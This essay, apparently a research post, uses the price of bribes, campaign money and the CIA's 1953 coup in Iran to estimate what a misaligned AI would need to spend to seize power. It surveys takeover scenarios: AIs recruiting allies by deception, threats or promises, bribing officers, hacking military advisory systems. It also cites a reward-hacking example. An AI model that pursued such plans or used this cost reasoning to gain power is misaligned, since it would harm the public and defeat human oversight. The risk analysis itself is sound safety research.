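# What money buys in politics, bribery and covert regime change, and what an AI would need to spend

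## What counts as buying power, and how to read a recorded price

Governments, companies and private individuals have long paid other people to change who holds power or how it is used. Some of these payments are lawful, such as campaign donations and lobbyists' fees, while others, such as bribes to legislators, are crimes almost everywhere. Governments have also secretly paid for coups in other countries. Historians, prosecutors and economists have put figures on many of these payments, but the figures are hard to reconcile at first. On 4 April 1953 the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) approved a budget of $1 million for bringing down Mohammad Mossadeq, the prime minister of Iran, according to *Preliminary Steps, Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, a chapter of the CIA's secret history. Mossadeq fell that August. Many candidates for high office in the United States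 now lose after spending far more than that, even allowing for inflation.

Such sums matter to the study of risks from artificial intelligence because an AI system that tried to gain power over people would probably need some people's help, at least early on, and might have to pay for it. Under present law it would have no money of its own, because AI systems are the property of the companies that create them and cannot hold assets or make contracts (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). Some writers want to keep this restriction as a safeguard. *AIs as Economic Agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, recommends that AIs should at first only administer money on behalf of humans. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs property and contract rights. They acknowledge the worry that these rights could let AIs gather the means to disempower humanity,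 but argue that an AI would weigh the expected gain from such an attempt against the gain from continued trade, and that trade would usually be worth more.

An AI's lack of property would be more of an obstacle the more it had to spend on the help that matters. If that help cost a few million dollars, a small gap in the legal barrier would be enough, but the barrier would be a considerable obstacle if the cost were hundreds of billions.

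The barrier itself is not settled. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, explains that legal personhood includes the ability to own property and open a bank account, and cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear of corporations with no humans behind them "lobbying politicians". Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists bills in several other US states. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that Delaware officials, by contrast, are considering a draft law, not yet before the legislature, that would let AI agents serve as the legal managers of a new kind of company. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think such a company would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights.

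Buying power is practical control over money, with or without legal title. The legal debate mostly concerns ownership. An Ohio bill would bar AIs from owning or controlling property and would attribute any assets associated with an AI to the person responsible for the system (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That would settle who holds title, but not who decides how the money is spent. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires the staff, all without any change in the law. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* raises the possibility that an AI might also rely on human allies to hold property for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special companies for AI agents. It concedes that these might give a badly behaved agent resources it could not otherwise easily assemble, but argues that without them such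 an agent would look for resources in places less visible to the law.

### Misaligned AI, decisive cooperation and institutional capture

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. These goals need not be sinister. Salib and Goldstein retell how engineers trained a program to steer a boat through a video game. They rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. This does little harm in a game, but it is a worry in far more capable systems because money and authority are useful for almost any goal. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" to mean that agents with very different final goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps.

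Decisive cooperation is help from people without whom an attempt to take power would fail, such as military commanders, legislators or broadcasters. Most paid help isn't decisive. If one of Luna's shop assistants leaves, Luna can hire another. In April 1953, CIA planners studying Mossadeq's position thought that the Shah of Iran and General Fazlollah Zahedi, a former minister, would have a good chance of removing him with the agency's backing. Their chances would be particularly good if they could put the largest crowds on the streets and if a sizable part of the Tehran garrison refused Mossadeq's orders. The soldiers were hard to replace, and the planners mainly wanted them to do nothing.

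Institutional capture is lasting control over what a legislature, court, agency or news outlet does, while its outward form stays in place. The CIA team in Tehran had "purchased", in the agency's own phrase, members of Iran's parliament who were to vote Mossadeq out of office. That vote would have been decisive cooperation on one day. It would have been capture only if the deputies had kept voting as their paymasters wished, on other matters and under other prime ministers. A single act is bought for a lump sum, while control usually costs so much a month for as long as the buyer wants it. Comparing a lump sum with a monthly rate can easily make capture look cheaper than it is.

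### Price, cost, value and effect

A recorded price is the sum that documents show someone paid. The $1 million for Iran does not quite qualify because it was a ceiling, up to which the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief could spend without asking again. The payment that can be traced to a named person is much smaller. Gasiorowski (2000), in *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran*, found that at least $60,000, and possibly much more, went to Zahedi "to win additional friends and to influence key people". It is unclear what this money bought. Donald Wilber, the CIA planner who wrote the agency's history, denied that anyone had bribed Iranian officers, but Gasiorowski found it hard to see how else Zahedi might have used the cash.

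The full cost includes everything else the buyer needed for the payment to work. In Iran that meant salaried intelligence officers, an embassy to shelter them, and agents and propagandists the CIA had already recruited. The British also paid part of the bill and lent their own network of Iranian agents, as Gasiorowski notes in a commentary that the National Security Archive (2000), a research library in Washington, published alongside Wilber's history. Probably little of this came out of the $1 million. Someone who arrived in Tehran with $1 million and no network would have been attempting a different and more expensive operation.

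Value is what the result is worth to the buyer. Wilber wrote that US officials had concluded that Iran was "in real danger of falling behind the Iron Curtain", and a government that believes this will pay far more than $1 million if it has to. The person selling help also has a limit, the least they would accept given what happens to them if the scheme goes wrong. Write *s* for the seller's minimum, *v* for the buyer's value and *p* for the price. A deal needs

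*s* ≤ *p* ≤ *v*.

A recorded price is at least the minimum the seller would have accepted and at most the maximum the buyer would have paid. When a general takes $60,000 from the CIA, he might have accepted less, and the CIA might have paid more. We also can't infer from this payment what another general would have asked for.

The effect of a payment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In the Iranian case, that difference is very uncertain. The first coup attempt failed. The demonstrations that drove Mossadeq out a few days later were only "partially spontaneous", according to the CIA history, but the spontaneous part could still have been large. Gasiorowski mentions a former CIA officer who credited the result to two ayatollahs acting without American help.

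Suppose, for illustration, that Mossadeq had a 20 per cent chance of falling that summer anyway, and that $1 million raised it to 60 per cent. The money then bought 40 percentage points, so over many such cases each additional success would cost an average of $2.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.4). If his chance of falling was already 50 per cent, the same recorded budget of $1 million bought only ten points, and each additional success would cost $10 million.

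The same reasoning makes the contrast with elections somewhat less surprising. A losing candidate's spending may have moved many votes, while the winner's spending moved as many back. A loser's high spending is therefore weak evidence that money has no effect. For the same reason, we can infer little about whether money has a large effect from the winning side's low spending in Iran.

### Putting $1 million of 1953 into today's money

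Old prices are usually converted to today's money using consumer prices. The US consumer price index averaged 26.7 in 1953 and 313.7 in 2024, nearly twelve times as high, so the CIA's $1 million had about the purchasing power of $12 million in 2024.

The alternative is to compare the sum with the economy of the country where the CIA meant to spend it. Estimates of Iran's national output in 1953 are rough, so I use round numbers to illustrate the method. If output was $2 billion, $1 million was 0.05 per cent of it. Iran's annual output in the early 2020s was about $400 billion, and 0.05 per cent of that is $200 million. The result would be $400 million if output in 1953 was really $1 billion, and $100 million if it was $4 billion. All three results are many times the $12 million that adjusting for consumer prices gives.

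The two answers differ because consumer prices track only inflation, while an economy also grows with population and output per person. In round numbers, US prices rose about twelvefold, Iran's population fivefold, and its income per head, adjusted for US inflation, a little more than threefold. Multiplying these gives the two-hundredfold growth in the economy's dollar size.

Which conversion to use depends on what the money was for. Consumer prices suit things like printing, petrol and rent. They are a poor guide for bribes, which are better measured against incomes, because an officer or a deputy is tempted by a sum that is large relative to their income. When average Iranian income was $110 a year, $1 million was about 9,000 years of income, and the same number of years at the average income of the early 2020s comes to about $40 million. Zahedi's $60,000 becomes roughly $700,000 by consumer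 prices and $2.4 million by incomes. Share of the whole economy is the right measure when the aim is to sway a country at large, for instance by outspending rivals who draw on the same economy.

Exchange rates also complicate this, because people in Tehran used rials. Gasiorowski cites an eyewitness, Kennett Love, who said that so much American money went into organising the crowds that the dollar fell from 128 rials to less than 80. $1 million was worth 128 million rials at the higher rate and under 80 million at the lower one, so the budget would have lost more than a third of its local value as the CIA spent it. If Love was right about the cause, the sum was large enough to move the city's currency market, which is a reason to measure it against the local economy. But traders may also have marked up the rial because they expected a government with Western backing.

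### Where the figures come from, and which cases are missing

Most prices for covert operations come from declassified histories, which reach the public late and incomplete. Wilber wrote an internal CIA history of the 1953 coup in Iran in March 1954. He was not in Iran during the coup and relied on cables and on interviews with people who had been there. CIA staff later destroyed many of the underlying files. Another internal CIA history, Corrigan's *The Battle for Iran*, dates the loss of most of the operation's correspondence to 1962, and investigators from the US National Archives concluded in 2000 that nobody had authorised the destruction. When the National Security Archive sued for Wilber's history and one other, the CIA released a single sentence out of 339 pages. The public has Wilber's text because a former official gave it to the *New York Times* in 2000. In 2017 the CIA released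 fuller versions of Corrigan's history and of Koch's *Zendebad, Shah!* (1998), both of which it had earlier released only with heavy cuts.

Indictments are better on amounts and dates, since prosecutors must be ready to prove each payment in court. For the same reason, they tend to leave out cash that nobody witnessed, and until a verdict they give only the prosecution's side. A ledger that police seize from a briber was written for private use, and it can include payments that worked and that no court would otherwise have heard of. But its entries may be false. A go-between who pockets part of each bribe, for example, has a motive to record the full amount as paid. Of these sources, only experiments measure effect directly. Researchers randomly choose who receives a payment or an offer, compare them with those who don't, and count the failures as well as the successes. Law and ethics allow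 this only where the stakes are low, so it can't be used to study coups.

Selection bias is the error of treating known cases as typical when they are not. It probably makes successful coups look cheaper than they are. During the 1990s three CIA directors in turn promised to release records on Iran and ten other operations, all of which the National Security Archive describes as widely known. A plot that failed before anyone noticed it would not be on such a list. Some failures are famous, so the bias is not total, but it could still be large. The cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If ten plots cost $1 million each and two of them work, the cost per success is $5 million, but someone who has heard only of those two will put it at $1 million.

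With bribes, the bias runs the other way on the chance of success, because a collection of court cases makes bribery look as if it always ends in court. The bias in price could go in either direction. Imagine 100 bribes, half of them careful payments of $50,000 and half clumsy ones of $10,000. The true average is $30,000. If the authorities discover 2 per cent of the careful bribes and 20 per cent of the clumsy ones, eleven cases come to light, and they average under $14,000. If large sums attract attention and the two discovery rates are reversed, eleven cases still come to light, but they average over $46,000. Nobody can tell from the eleven cases alone whether to correct their average up or down.

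## Three views on whether money would limit an AI seeking power

The CIA's $1 million for Iran can support opposite conclusions. It may mean that power is cheap enough for a misaligned AI with a modest fortune to buy a great deal of it. Or it may mean very little, because the CIA could also draw on American state power and Iranian discontent. Some people who write about AI think the sum hardly matters either way, because an AI could get people's help without paying for it or manage without their help.

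### Influence is cheap

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions of dollars. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) restated the puzzle with figures for 2000, when candidates, parties and organisations raised about $3 billion and the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million that year, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts, so donations came to roughly one cent for every $100 of contracts. If donations swayed even a small part of such spending, the return would be far higher than a company could earn from a new factory.

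One explanation for how little people spend on politics is that donations don't sway it. The other is that they do, or could, but hardly anyone takes the opportunity. The blogger Scott Alexander leans towards the second in *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He added up American spending on candidates, lobbying, think tanks and advocacy groups, which came to about $2 billion less than Americans spend on almonds in a year. Newspapers and websites seemed underpriced to him too. The *Washington Post* sold for $250 million in 2013, a price Alexander thought reflected its subscriptions and advertising but not its political influence.

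Alexander's explanation is that people can't coordinate. A company that pays to change a law shares the benefit with competitors who paid nothing, so each company gives a token amount and waits for the others. A buyer who expected to keep most of the benefit would not have this problem. In *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander asked whether a billionaire willing to spend a substantial share of a fortune on politics could "just take over everything". He meant human billionaires, but many copies of an AI with one goal and one budget would be at least as well coordinated.

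The people selling influence also have a coordination problem, which can lead them to sell their votes for less than they lose as a result. *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) shows this with a model in which a lobbyist wants a law that voters will dislike. If the law passes, voters punish the whole legislature, and every member loses *C*ₒ, however they voted. If it fails, voters punish only the members who supported it, and each of those loses *C*ₚ. A member who expects the law to pass will lose *C*ₒ either way, so a tiny bribe is enough to win their vote. A member who expects it to fail wants at least *C*ₚ. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the legislature may sell the law for almost nothing or refuse to sell it.

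A rich enough lobbyist can rule out the refusal. If the law needs *Y* votes and is worth *R* to the lobbyist, passage is the only stable outcome when

*R* ≥ *Y* × *C*ₚ.

If a chamber has 100 members, 51 votes pass a law, *C*ₚ is $10,000 and *C*ₒ is $1 million, the law needs to be worth only $510,000 to the lobbyist, though it costs the members $100 million in total. The lobbyist may not have to spend the $510,000, because the price of a vote falls to zero once everyone expects the law to pass.

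Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, similarly finds that an outsider can control a committee's decisions at no cost if the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from the rest. Suppose the outsider promises each member a large sum for voting as the outsider wishes if that vote is decisive, and a trivial sum if it isn't. Each member then does better by voting that way. But if they all do, no single vote is decisive, so the outsider never owes the large sums.

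These results depend on members acting separately. Rasmusen and Ramseyer find that legislators who can negotiate with each other at least recover their costs, and that those who can also enforce their agreements receive close to the law's full value to the lobbyist. The price also rises if voters punish members for their own votes, because members who vote yes must be compensated for that punishment. Real parliaments have party whips and published voting records, so a price of zero is unlikely. Still, the models show how a vote could sell for far less than it is worth to the buyer, even when the seller is rational.

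### Money is weak

Ansolabehere and his co-authors prefer the other answer to Tullock's question. They argue that if donations earned such returns, companies would rush to give more, which they don't. In Cato Unbound's *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (2013), Ansolabehere wrote that if politics reliably paid so well, "every large company would be in the game". Yet around 2000, some 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which companies and unions give to candidates. Only 4 per cent of PAC donations to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

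On this account, most donors give because they like taking part. Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 in the 2000 elections, and few of them can have seen that as an investment. A working-paper version of their article, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, counts only one in four earlier studies as supporting the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

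Some companies do gain a lot by spending very little. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) summarises Ansolabehere's reply that others spend heavily and get nothing, so the expected return is modest. Looking only at the winners makes subsidies seem cheaper than they are. If twenty companies each spend $1 million and one of them wins a subsidy worth $22 million, the winner gets back 22 times what it spent, but the group as a whole earns only 10 per cent.

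Prices may also be low because the votes for sale are on minor questions. John Schilling, a reader replying to Alexander on Slate Star Codex, argued that members of Congress have little freedom to sell their votes if they want to keep their seats. Nobody could pay the member for North Dakota enough to vote for limits on carbon emissions. A vote on a dull question such as licences for lorry drivers may be cheap, because few voters care and only one group wants it enough to pay. An AI trying to buy the means of taking power would be asking for things much more like the carbon vote.

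Another reader compared politics to a dollar auction, a game in which people bid for a dollar and both the winner and the runner-up pay their bids. Either everyone tends to bid very little, or two bidders keep raising each other until both have offered more than a dollar. Political spending is somewhat similar, since opposing sums cancel out and the losers don't get their money back. If so, spending is low today because nobody is trying very hard to win. A serious attempt to buy control could set off an expensive contest, and other readers thought it would also unite everyone the buyer threatened.

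Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, arguing that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, rather than from intelligence or resources. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, and a rival would not gain that legitimacy just by being richer or smarter. One reader answered that thousands of copies of one AI could combine the scientific and social skills usually spread over different people. That could make an AI much better at winning trust, though it would still have to earn that trust.

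The political writer Richard Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that some aims are out of reach at any level of intelligence, such as persuading Xi Jinping to resign and take up American football. He adds that an AI moving towards power in small steps would find each step harder than the last, since fooling a few engineers is much easier than taking over a state, and that delay would give people time to respond. Hanania says that he is a novice on AI and has little confidence in the argument. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama reaches a similar conclusion about economic growth in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He writes that a machine could design a good water system for a poor city but could not overcome the unions, ministers and armed water sellers who stand in the way.

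Military support may be the hardest kind to buy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects others to stay loyal has good reason to refuse a bribe, since joining a coup that nobody else joins can mean prison or death.

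This is close to the legislators' game, except that the players expect the scheme to fail and *C*ₚ is enormous. If a coup needed 500 officers and each put the cost of a failed attempt at $5 million, the buyer would have to be ready to spend $2.5 billion to be sure of changing that expectation, compared with $510,000 for the law. A much smaller sum could be enough if the officers already doubted one another's loyalty. People who think money has little power therefore put great weight on existing discontent. They would say that in 1953 the CIA paid for the last part of a coup that Iranians had largely brought about themselves.

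### Money is replaceable

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, asks readers to suppose that AIs about as capable as people have, for whatever reason, set out together to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies would lack a safe place to run, because people could shut down the servers once they noticed trouble. The AIs would therefore have reason to recruit human allies who could rent buildings and servers in their own names.

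Karnofsky thinks the AIs might recruit these allies by manipulation, deception or threats, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once AIs are in charge. They would not need a large fund to begin with, because they could give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies could pay the rent from the proceeds. Karnofsky does not estimate what any of this would cost. The argument depends on all the AIs cooperating, and a few isolated copies would be in a much weaker position.

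The researcher Carl Shulman told Patel in a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that an AI could steal enough money to hire people for particular jobs, but that even tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national-scale army. For that, the AI would need the support of governments or factions, and Shulman expects it to offer them technology in return. A country that had fallen behind in AI might supply labour and factory sites in exchange for the most advanced systems. The AI could hand over something useful at once as proof, and point out that another government might take the deal if this one refused. It could also threaten whole countries, or individual leaders, with destruction.

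Shulman compares an AI seeking power to the Spaniards who conquered Mexico. The Spaniards were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone, but their weapons let them win local battles, and peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them. These allies made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the empire, and the Spaniards later subjugated them as well. On this account, the allies wanted above all to be rid of the Aztecs, so the Spaniards did not need to buy their loyalty. Shulman adds that an AI could also make its allies' forces much more effective, and would then need fewer allies. He is more cautious about propaganda, because people often resist persuasion.

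Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build an army of robots. Shulman agreed that one might hope not, but thought a skilled negotiator would have many arguments, especially if governments distrusted one another more than they distrusted the AI.

A promise saves money only if people believe it. Suppose a general would want $10 million in cash to join a plot, and gives the plot a 5 per cent chance of success and a victorious AI a 20 per cent chance of keeping its word. A reward payable after victory is then worth 1 per cent of its face value to the general (0.05 × 0.2), so the AI would have to promise $1 billion to match the cash. An AI that had taken control of a country could afford that, but the general knows that no court would enforce the promise.

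Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a future in which a plotter might not need the general. Their main concern is a human leader who uses AI to seize power, although they add that a deceptively misaligned AI might help with such a coup and then take power itself. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed only one person would remove that restraint. The leader might persuade the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons that put his orders above the law. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into the weapons, or someone might hack them. A company with far better AI than anyone else might build its own weapons in secret. The plotter would not need control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

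Forethought also describes a coup in which human soldiers remain but rely on an AI system for advice. The plotters hack the system, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers are so expensive to bribe because they expect each other to stay loyal. If they believed the message, that expectation would disappear without the plotters paying anyone.

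All this concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025, and most of the routes require armies or ministries to be using such systems widely. An AI without that access would still have to deal with people. Replacing people is also expensive, because robots need factories and AI workers need chips. In the report's scenario of a secret private army, the company first raises trillions of dollars. Money therefore matters much less when someone else has already paid for the hardware and the AI only has to take control of it.

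### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what an AI would have to spend to take power. *AI takeover*, by the campaign group PauseAI, includes making money and hiring people in its account of how a takeover might happen, but gives no amount. The nearest figures are for preventing a catastrophe. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate that their organisation, ControlAI, would need about $50 million a year for a "concrete chance" of securing an international ban on superintelligent AI within a few years.

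*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a campaign with that budget a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban. If the campaign took three years and a ban was otherwise impossible, the cost per success would be $1.5 billion. This figure is very uncertain, since a reader there quotes a footnote saying that the probabilities come "mostly" from "gut feeling". It also covers a lawful campaign asking governments to use powers they already have, which is very different from buying control over those governments.

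According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, the economist Charles Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or about $300 billion, on reducing AI risk can be justified. This is an estimate of what safety is worth, not of what an attacker would have to pay.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about whether small sums have ever changed who rules a country. Nobody disputes that some recorded prices are low. The dispute is over how much effect the money had, and the best evidence on that is the history of covert operations and bribed officers.

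Elections need separate treatment because opponents can usually see the spending and respond to it. If money still wins elections, a rich AI could gain lawful authority without corrupting anyone in office, but if opponents' spending mostly cancels out its own, the AI would have to buy influence over people who already hold power.

Those people may not keep doing what they were paid to do. Rasmusen and Ramseyer assume for simplicity that a law stays in force once a lobbyist has paid for it, but they note earlier work by William Landes and Richard Posner, who thought lobbyists pay less because legislators can't guarantee this. If Landes and Posner are right, some bribes are small because the buyer can't count on the result lasting. Someone who wanted lasting control would have to keep paying or find some other hold over the official.

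Also, all the historical prices are what people charged other people or governments. A general who knew the buyer was an AI might ask for much more, or refuse at any price, while one who thought it was an ordinary company might ask for less. Those who think money is replaceable expect technology and threats to reduce the cash an AI would need. People who think money is weak expect an AI without a state behind it to pay extra because it couldn't offer the protection and credibility that the CIA could.

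Finally, the total cost may differ from the sum of each person's individual price. If an AI needed ten people's help and each would give it for $1 million, the total could be $10 million. It would be higher if each of them realised that the scheme would fail without them and raised their price, or if every new recruit made it more likely that someone would go to the police. It could be lower if the first few recruits convinced the rest that the AI was going to win, much as votes in the model legislature become free once everyone expects the law to pass.

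## What covert regime changes cost

Covert regime change is a government's secret, deniable attempt to replace another country's rulers. People who think power is cheap are often thinking of such operations, especially the 1953 coup in Iran. Three internal CIA histories of that coup are now public, so we can trace some of the money and compare its role with the other factors that helped bring Mossadeq down.

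### Iran, April to August 1953

Mossadeq nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, and in October 1952 he broke off relations with Britain, forcing its diplomats and intelligence officers to leave Iran. The British were the first to suggest a coup. They proposed it to the Americans late that year, but the Truman administration thought it too risky, according to *The Collapse Narrative*, a study of the American decision. Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953. According to the CIA history quoted earlier, Wilber's *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (1969), American policy changed after an Iranian general asked in March whether the United States would secretly support a military move against Mossadeq.

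At the start of April, Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the CIA's Near East and Africa Division, asked for money under conditions set out in his *Memorandum From the Chief of the Near East and Africa Division*. The agency would commit nothing until the ambassador and the CIA's representative were both satisfied about "the intentions and capabilities of the instigator", and would then pay in instalments. The instigator was probably the general who had made the approach in March. CIA officers soon found that he had no concrete plan and was in no position to act, so the conditions may have kept the agency from wasting money on him. The officers turned to Zahedi instead.

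American and British officers drew up a joint plan in Cyprus in May. The CIA's *Summary of an Operational Plan* (1953) lists money for the preliminary stage as the first item, including one contribution of $25,000. Gasiorowski's figure of at least $60,000 for Zahedi comes from a later draft of this plan, so it is the amount the planners intended to pay. If Zahedi received the money, it had achieved little by July. When the CIA pressed him to list the forces he could count on, he claimed none of the five army brigades in Tehran.

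On 20 May, CIA headquarters authorised its Tehran station to spend one million rials a week buying the cooperation of members of parliament. At Wilber's rate of 90 rials to the dollar, that was about $11,000 a week, or a hundred times what an average Iranian earned in a year. If the station spent the full amount every week until early August, when Mossadeq held a referendum on closing the parliament, it spent about $120,000 in total.

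This did not give the CIA control of the chamber. On 1 July Mossadeq's candidate for speaker won by 41 votes to 31, so his opponents would have needed six more members to change sides to win. Wilber does not say whether the bought deputies had instructions for that vote. Mossadeq then dissolved the parliament. Koch notes that Mossadeq told a German newspaper in 1962 that he had done this to avoid a confidence vote that would have brought down his government.

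The payments may therefore have had a large effect, though not the one the CIA intended. The planners had wanted a lawful vote against Mossadeq. Instead, Mossadeq held a rigged referendum, with separate polling places for "yes" and "no", which turned liberals as well as conservatives against him. The Shah also believed that closing the parliament would give him the constitutional power to dismiss the prime minister. But many deputies had already turned against Mossadeq for their own reasons, so the CIA's money was not the only cause.

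The station also lent a newspaper owner about $45,000, hoping that his paper would become more cooperative. He signed notes for the loan, so the station would lose the money only if he didn't repay it. By early August some 20 newspapers were attacking Mossadeq fiercely, and they printed about 15 cartoons that CIA artists had prepared. But when the coup seemed to have failed, the newspaper *Ettelaat* condemned it, although its publisher had assured the station of his support. The planners had also hoped to enlist leading clerics, but Gasiorowski found that the clerics would not make the commitments the plan required.

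The CIA needed the Shah's cooperation most, and it used pressure rather than money to get it. It sent him his twin sister, then a British agent, then an American general who had trained Iran's rural police in the 1940s. The BBC broadcast a phrase that the Shah had chosen, to prove that the agent spoke for the British government. Roosevelt saw the Shah several times and threatened to leave the country in disgust. The Shah doubted that the army would follow him and repeatedly refused to sign anything. On 13 August he signed one decree dismissing Mossadeq and another appointing Zahedi.

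The CIA had spent four months preparing the plan, which called for the officers to act on the night of 15 August. By five that afternoon the army's chief of staff, who was loyal to Mossadeq, knew the details, because one of the plotters had talked. Loyal troops arrested the colonel who was carrying the Shah's decree to Mossadeq. The general who was supposed to take over army headquarters saw tanks outside it, lost his nerve and went into hiding. At 5.45 the next morning Tehran radio announced that the government had defeated a coup, and the Shah fled to Baghdad and then to Rome.

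For the next three days the station improvised. It hid Zahedi and other plotters in the embassy compound and in Americans' houses. Its agents got copies of the Shah's decrees into newspapers and army barracks. On 18 August the government offered 100,000 rials (about $1,100, or ten years of average income) for information on where Zahedi was, but few Iranians could claim it. That evening the CIA's agents sent out gangs posing as members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, to loot shops. Real Tudeh members had been pulling down royal statues. Officials in Washington had given up, and they sent a message calling off the operation.

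On the morning of 19 August, crowds supporting the Shah gathered around Tehran's bazaar. CIA agents led some of them to newspaper offices, which the crowds wrecked or burned. Weightlifters and wrestlers from the city's athletic clubs drew more people in. Koch thinks the Rashidian brothers, Britain's main agents in Tehran, had almost certainly arranged this. By noon, tanks and truckloads of soldiers had joined the crowds. They captured the radio station soon after two, and Mossadeq's house fell that evening.

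### How much the CIA spent, and whether it bought the crowds

The $1 million of April 1953 was a spending limit. *Memorandum Prepared in the Directorate of Plans, Central Intelligence Agency*, which the State Department has published, puts the total at $5,330,000. This apparently includes a grant to cover the expenses of Zahedi's new government until official American aid arrived, but the State Department has kept the size of the grant secret. On 14 August the CIA's Tehran station had suggested that the new government would need $5 million almost immediately, because Iran's treasury was empty.

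If the CIA gave exactly that, everything else cost $330,000. The payments already mentioned (Zahedi's $60,000, the newspaper owner's $45,000 and up to $120,000 for deputies) total up to $225,000, which would leave about $100,000 for agents, propaganda and crowds. If the grant was only $4.3 million, the operation used its full $1 million. Either way, the CIA spent several times as much on the new government's first bills as on bringing it to power. Both calculations probably leave out some British spending.

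The cost of the crowds can't be reconstructed in the same way, because Wilber's narrative of those days gives no price for them. The best-known evidence of heavy spending is Kennett Love's claim that American money drove the dollar down from 128 rials to less than 80. This is harder to believe if 90 rials was the market rate in May, because most of the fall would then have happened well before August. The CIA's money was also small compared with the cash in circulation. *The Collapse Narrative* reports that Mossadeq's government issued two billion rials between July 1952 and January 1953, raising the amount in circulation by 20 per cent, to roughly 12 billion. The CIA's whole $1 million was worth 90 million rials, less than 1 per cent of that. Still, the market for dollars was much smaller than the total stock of cash, so a few large sales could have moved the exchange rate for a time.

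Historians also disagree about how far the CIA was responsible for the crowds. In a commentary that Byrne (2000) published with the CIA history, Gasiorowski concluded that the agency "extensively stage-managed the entire coup". Koch, writing for the CIA, accepts that its agents helped start the demonstrations but thinks the demonstrations then grew spontaneously. He adds that Roosevelt had neither the money nor the agents to start the similar demonstrations in distant cities. That is a good argument against the idea that the CIA paid for everything, although news from Tehran could have set off the demonstrations elsewhere. Wilber thought nobody would ever know how much of the day's activity the agents had caused.

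Documents released since then have not settled it. The National Security Archive (2018) published a British memorandum from the period, but the State Department's historians don't know where it came from. The Archive warns that reports written at the time were often unreliable.

Events a year earlier suggest that the crowds' own wishes mattered a great deal. In July 1952 Mossadeq resigned in a dispute with the Shah. The Shah appointed a new prime minister, whom the United States moved quickly to support, but huge demonstrations forced him to bring Mossadeq back within days. In August 1953 the Shah again appointed a new prime minister with American support, and this time the crowds were on the Shah's side. By then the CIA was supplying money and agents, but Mossadeq had also lost the support of one of his coalition parties, an important ayatollah, and the bazaar merchants who followed that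 ayatollah. Nobody can say with any confidence how much each of these changes contributed to the result.

Koch argues that Mossadeq would not have fallen without help, because no Iranian group could otherwise have challenged the Tudeh for control of Tehran's streets. The CIA had planned the attempt that collapsed on 15 August, trained one of the colonels and probably financed Zahedi, yet Koch says the collapse shows how a purely Iranian operation would have gone. The collapse is better evidence that a well-funded plot can fail because one person talks.

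### What the budget left out

The British supplied a network that the CIA could not have built in four months. The Rashidian brothers had contacts in parliament, the army, the press, the clergy and Tehran's street gangs. The CIA's station thought the British had exaggerated the brothers' value. Wilber considered their willingness to risk their property and their lives one of their greatest strengths, and they showed that willingness in August. The CIA also had its own agents, whom a previous station chief had spent five years developing.

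Britain was also putting Iran under economic pressure, which cost the country far more than the CIA's budget. Oil had provided about a third of the government's revenue and nearly two-thirds of its foreign currency. The British embargo cut exports from 31 million tonnes in 1950 to 14,000 tonnes in 1952, according to Corrigan, and oil revenue fell from £16 million to about £8 million. At the exchange rate of the time, Iran was losing more than $20 million a year. Britain also blocked shipments of sugar, steel and other goods, and Mossadeq had to put 20,000 dismissed oil workers on the government payroll.

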